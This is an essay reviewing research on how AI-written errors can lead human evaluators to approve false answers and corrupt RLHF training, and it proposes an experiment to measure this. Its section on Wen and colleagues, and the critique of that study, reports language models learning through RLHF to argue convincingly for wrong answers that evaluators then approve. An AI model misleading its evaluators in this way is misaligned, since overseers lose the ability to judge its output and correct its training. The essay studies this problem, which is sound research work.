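In a batch with 200 false answers and 800 true ones, evaluators who approve every true answer and catch 80% of the false ones let 40 false answers pass, so 4.8% of the approved answers are false. If they catch only 60%, 80 pass and the share is 9.1%.

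Adoption alone could cause this drop only if evaluators had adopted a quarter of the false claims they would otherwise have caught. Chan and colleagues measured an increase over control of about that size just after the robbery interview, but their chatbot insisted on its false details, and their participants were not looking for errors. Evaluators would also need to have seen each of these claims before, and someone who rates answers on unrelated topics will seldom see the same false claim twice. The risk is greater in a long document, or when an evaluator compares several answers from one model that all make the same mistake.

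Evaluators who have adopted a false claim could also reject true answers that contradict it. If they rejected 5% of the 800 correct answers for this reason, and still caught only 60% of the false ones, 9.5% of the approved answers would be false. The 40 wrong rejections would also train the reward model to penalise true answers.

Developers often ask several people to judge the same answer, but this helps less when each person is less accurate. If three people each independently catch 80% of 200 false answers, a majority vote lets through about 21, while one person would let through 40. If each catches 60%, the vote lets through about 70 instead of 80. The vote helps even less if all three have read the same false claim, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

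Even if evaluators catch only 60% of false answers, they approve true answers much more often than false ones, so training still favours the truth, though less strongly. Real harm is most likely for claims that few evaluators can check. Their judgements of these claims are already close to guesses, so a small bias could make the false answer more popular than the true one.

### Wrong answers that evaluators approved

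Wen and colleagues tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. They used small models that are now several generations old. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a passage of several thousand words, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

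The reading model went through RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which stood in for human judgement.

| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
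|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after the models were trained, although the models had hardly become more accurate. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

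In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

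Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions.

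In a reply printed with a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defended the design. They argued that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but Wen's evaluators had access to the passage. Without most of the story, the model itself also could not find the right answer, which is a different problem from being judged by a hurried evaluator.

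The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that the general risk exists, and write that it has already materialised in products trained on user feedback. The critique has less bearing on the results about the evaluators. Even if the training was unrealistic, people trying to find the right answer approved many more wrong answers when the arguments for them improved.

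### More confidence without better judgement

The deceptive explanations in Danry's study changed beliefs by giving people reasons. Explanations can also raise people's confidence simply by being longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each judge 40 answers from a language model, estimating the chance that each answer was right. Each person saw some answers to difficult exam questions and others to trivia questions.

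The researchers measured how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A person who is guessing scores 50% on this measure. Participants shown the models' normal explanations scored about 59% or 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

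In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, short ones had between 24 and 34, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

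If evaluators rate longer explanations more highly for this reason, the reward model will learn to score them higher, and the model trained on it will write longer ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be how the models came to write such convincing explanations, though they did not test it.

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped people judge its answers, but it did not help them answer the exam questions, because they still didn't know the right answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

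The same pattern appears in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), where 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Looking things up doesn't always help evaluators catch errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research GPT-4's long answers online, sometimes with GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers on average, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe.

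In another experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4. Some first read its arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. An evaluator who has seen only the case for a false answer may therefore benefit from reading the case against it, at least when the model can write a good one.

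Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment, in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who discussed the answer with the model for more than one turn were less likely to get it right. Much of the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If so, they mainly contributed knowledge that the model lacked. Coming to believe the model's false statements would replace some of that knowledge with errors.

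Evaluators also can't rely on feeling that they know the subject. People in Steyvers's study who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who felt more familiar with the topic and people who trusted chatbots more were both less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

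### Forgetting what came from the AI

To check a document against their own knowledge, reviewers need to know which of their beliefs they held before reading it. If they forget that a claim came from the document, they may mistake their memory of it for independent confirmation when they see the claim again.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember what an AI contributed to their work. They had 184 people think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and write a sentence about each solution. Participants had to use text from a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and worked alone on the rest. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or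 with the AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with the AI.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People did worst when they had written their own sentence about an idea from the AI. They identified the idea's source correctly 37.7% of the time, which is below chance with two possible answers, so forgetting and guessing can't be the whole explanation. Participants saw only the sentence in the test, and may have assumed that an idea in their own words was their own. When they had written the sentence alone, they claimed the idea as theirs 92.4% of the time if it was, and 62.3% of the time if it had come from the AI. The high score in the first row therefore partly reflects this assumption,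 not just memory.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they remembered the source of an idea correctly. Their confidence averaged 85 out of 100 when they had worked entirely alone and 80 when they had written up the AI's idea. But they were usually wrong about the source of the AI's ideas, and slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

A reviewer who rewrites an AI draft is in a similar position, because the claims come from the AI but some of the words are the reviewer's. Weeks later, the reviewer may remember a claim as something they knew and added. But Zindulka's participants proposed solutions to problems. People can also forget where a claim came from and still doubt it, and the researchers did not test whether forgetting an idea's source made people believe it more.

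Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people remember where they read factual claims. They showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on simplified pages from six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT's, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia's. In a surprise test afterwards, people recognised the statements well but remembered almost nothing about where they had read them. The researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. When people had forgotten which AI site a statement came from, the estimated chance that they still remembered it came from an AI site was zero, with a standard error of six percentage points. The equivalent chance for human-written sites was 12%.

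Participants had no reason to pay attention to the websites, so these figures probably understate what a careful evaluator would remember. Participants also remembered human sources poorly, so the problem is not limited to AI. Still, source monitoring research suggests that people are more likely to adopt a claim when it feels familiar and they have forgotten its source.

As a simple precaution, reviewers could note which claims they knew beforehand, which they have checked, and which they have only read in the document. The University of Bayreuth quotes similar advice to document from the start how a text came about, because students cannot be expected to reconstruct their use of AI from memory.

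### What research on reviewers has tested

Wen's experiment measured whether evaluators approved wrong answers, not whether they still believed those answers the next day or used them to judge anything else. The memory experiments tested lasting beliefs, but in participants who were not evaluating AI output. No published study seems to follow an error from an AI document into an evaluator's beliefs and then into that evaluator's later ratings, though two come close.

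Professional content moderators decide whether posts on online platforms break the rules. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) had 199 moderators in countries such as India and the Philippines rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, the moderators judged the accuracy of these headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the increase was similar for true and false headlines. Their work evidently did not make them immune to repetition, though the effect was small. The researchers warn that the effect could lower the quality of the data companies use to train automatic moderation systems.

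In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. For this group, repetition did not raise belief in the false headlines. Two larger surveys of the general public in India and the Philippines had the same result.

This is encouraging, because judging accuracy is part of an evaluator's job. But the moderators judged one headline at a time, and someone who gives a long report a single quality score may never consider most of its claims separately. People may also have remembered their first verdict and repeated it. If so, judging accuracy protects evaluators only when their first verdict is right, and those who approve a false claim might be more inclined to approve it again.

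In the second study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), people learned from a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong. They also had reading materials and internet access, and could earn a small bonus by reporting problems. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When they had encountered errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors did much better.

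So people can miss most of a chatbot's errors, even when they have a reason to report them, and then do badly on questions about the same material. But the participants in this study were new to the subject, so they had little knowledge to check the chatbot against. As in Sim and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group had accurate information, so the gap between the groups does not measure the harm from the errors alone. Participants who got a practice problem wrong also may not have given the chatbot's answer. And the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

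### An experiment that would follow the error

A direct test would start with long AI-written documents and 40 factual claims that evaluators are unlikely to know already. The researchers would prepare two versions of each document, one that states a claim falsely and one that omits it, and have fact-checkers confirm that everything else is correct. Each experienced evaluator would read false versions of 20 randomly chosen claims and would not see the other 20. The evaluators who did not see a given claim would be the control group for that claim.

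The evaluators would review the documents as they normally do. They would earn a bonus for each error they marked and lose some of it for each true statement they marked, because otherwise they could catch every error by marking everything. A second group would read the same documents without evaluating them, to show whether reviewing protects people from coming to believe the errors.

A week later, everyone would answer general-knowledge questions covering all 40 claims, with no mention of the documents, and then say where they had learned each answer. They would also rate a fresh set of AI answers, some of which repeat the false claims and some of which state the facts correctly. Half of them would do the ratings before the questions, so that the questions could not affect those ratings. The researchers would then calculate, for false answers:

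effect on later ratings = approval rate for claims met a week earlier − approval rate for claims not met

The same subtraction for correct answers would show whether evaluators had begun to reject them. If evaluators approved 25% of false answers when they had met the claim before and 20% when they had not, exposure would have raised approval by five percentage points. If this difference had a standard deviation of 16 points across evaluators, a study would need about 80 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points. It would need more if some claims were much easier to adopt than others.

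The researchers could also test whether evaluators come to believe only the errors they miss, by pointing out a random half of the errors at the end of the review. Comparing caught errors with missed ones wouldn't settle this, because people who catch an error usually know more about the subject. If evaluators later believed few of the errors pointed out to them, better error detection would solve most of the problem. If they still believed many, developers would also need to keep evaluators from rating answers on topics where they had recently read false claims.

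At the end, the researchers would have to correct every planted error and explain why it was wrong. Otherwise, the evaluators might still believe the errors when they return to their ordinary work.
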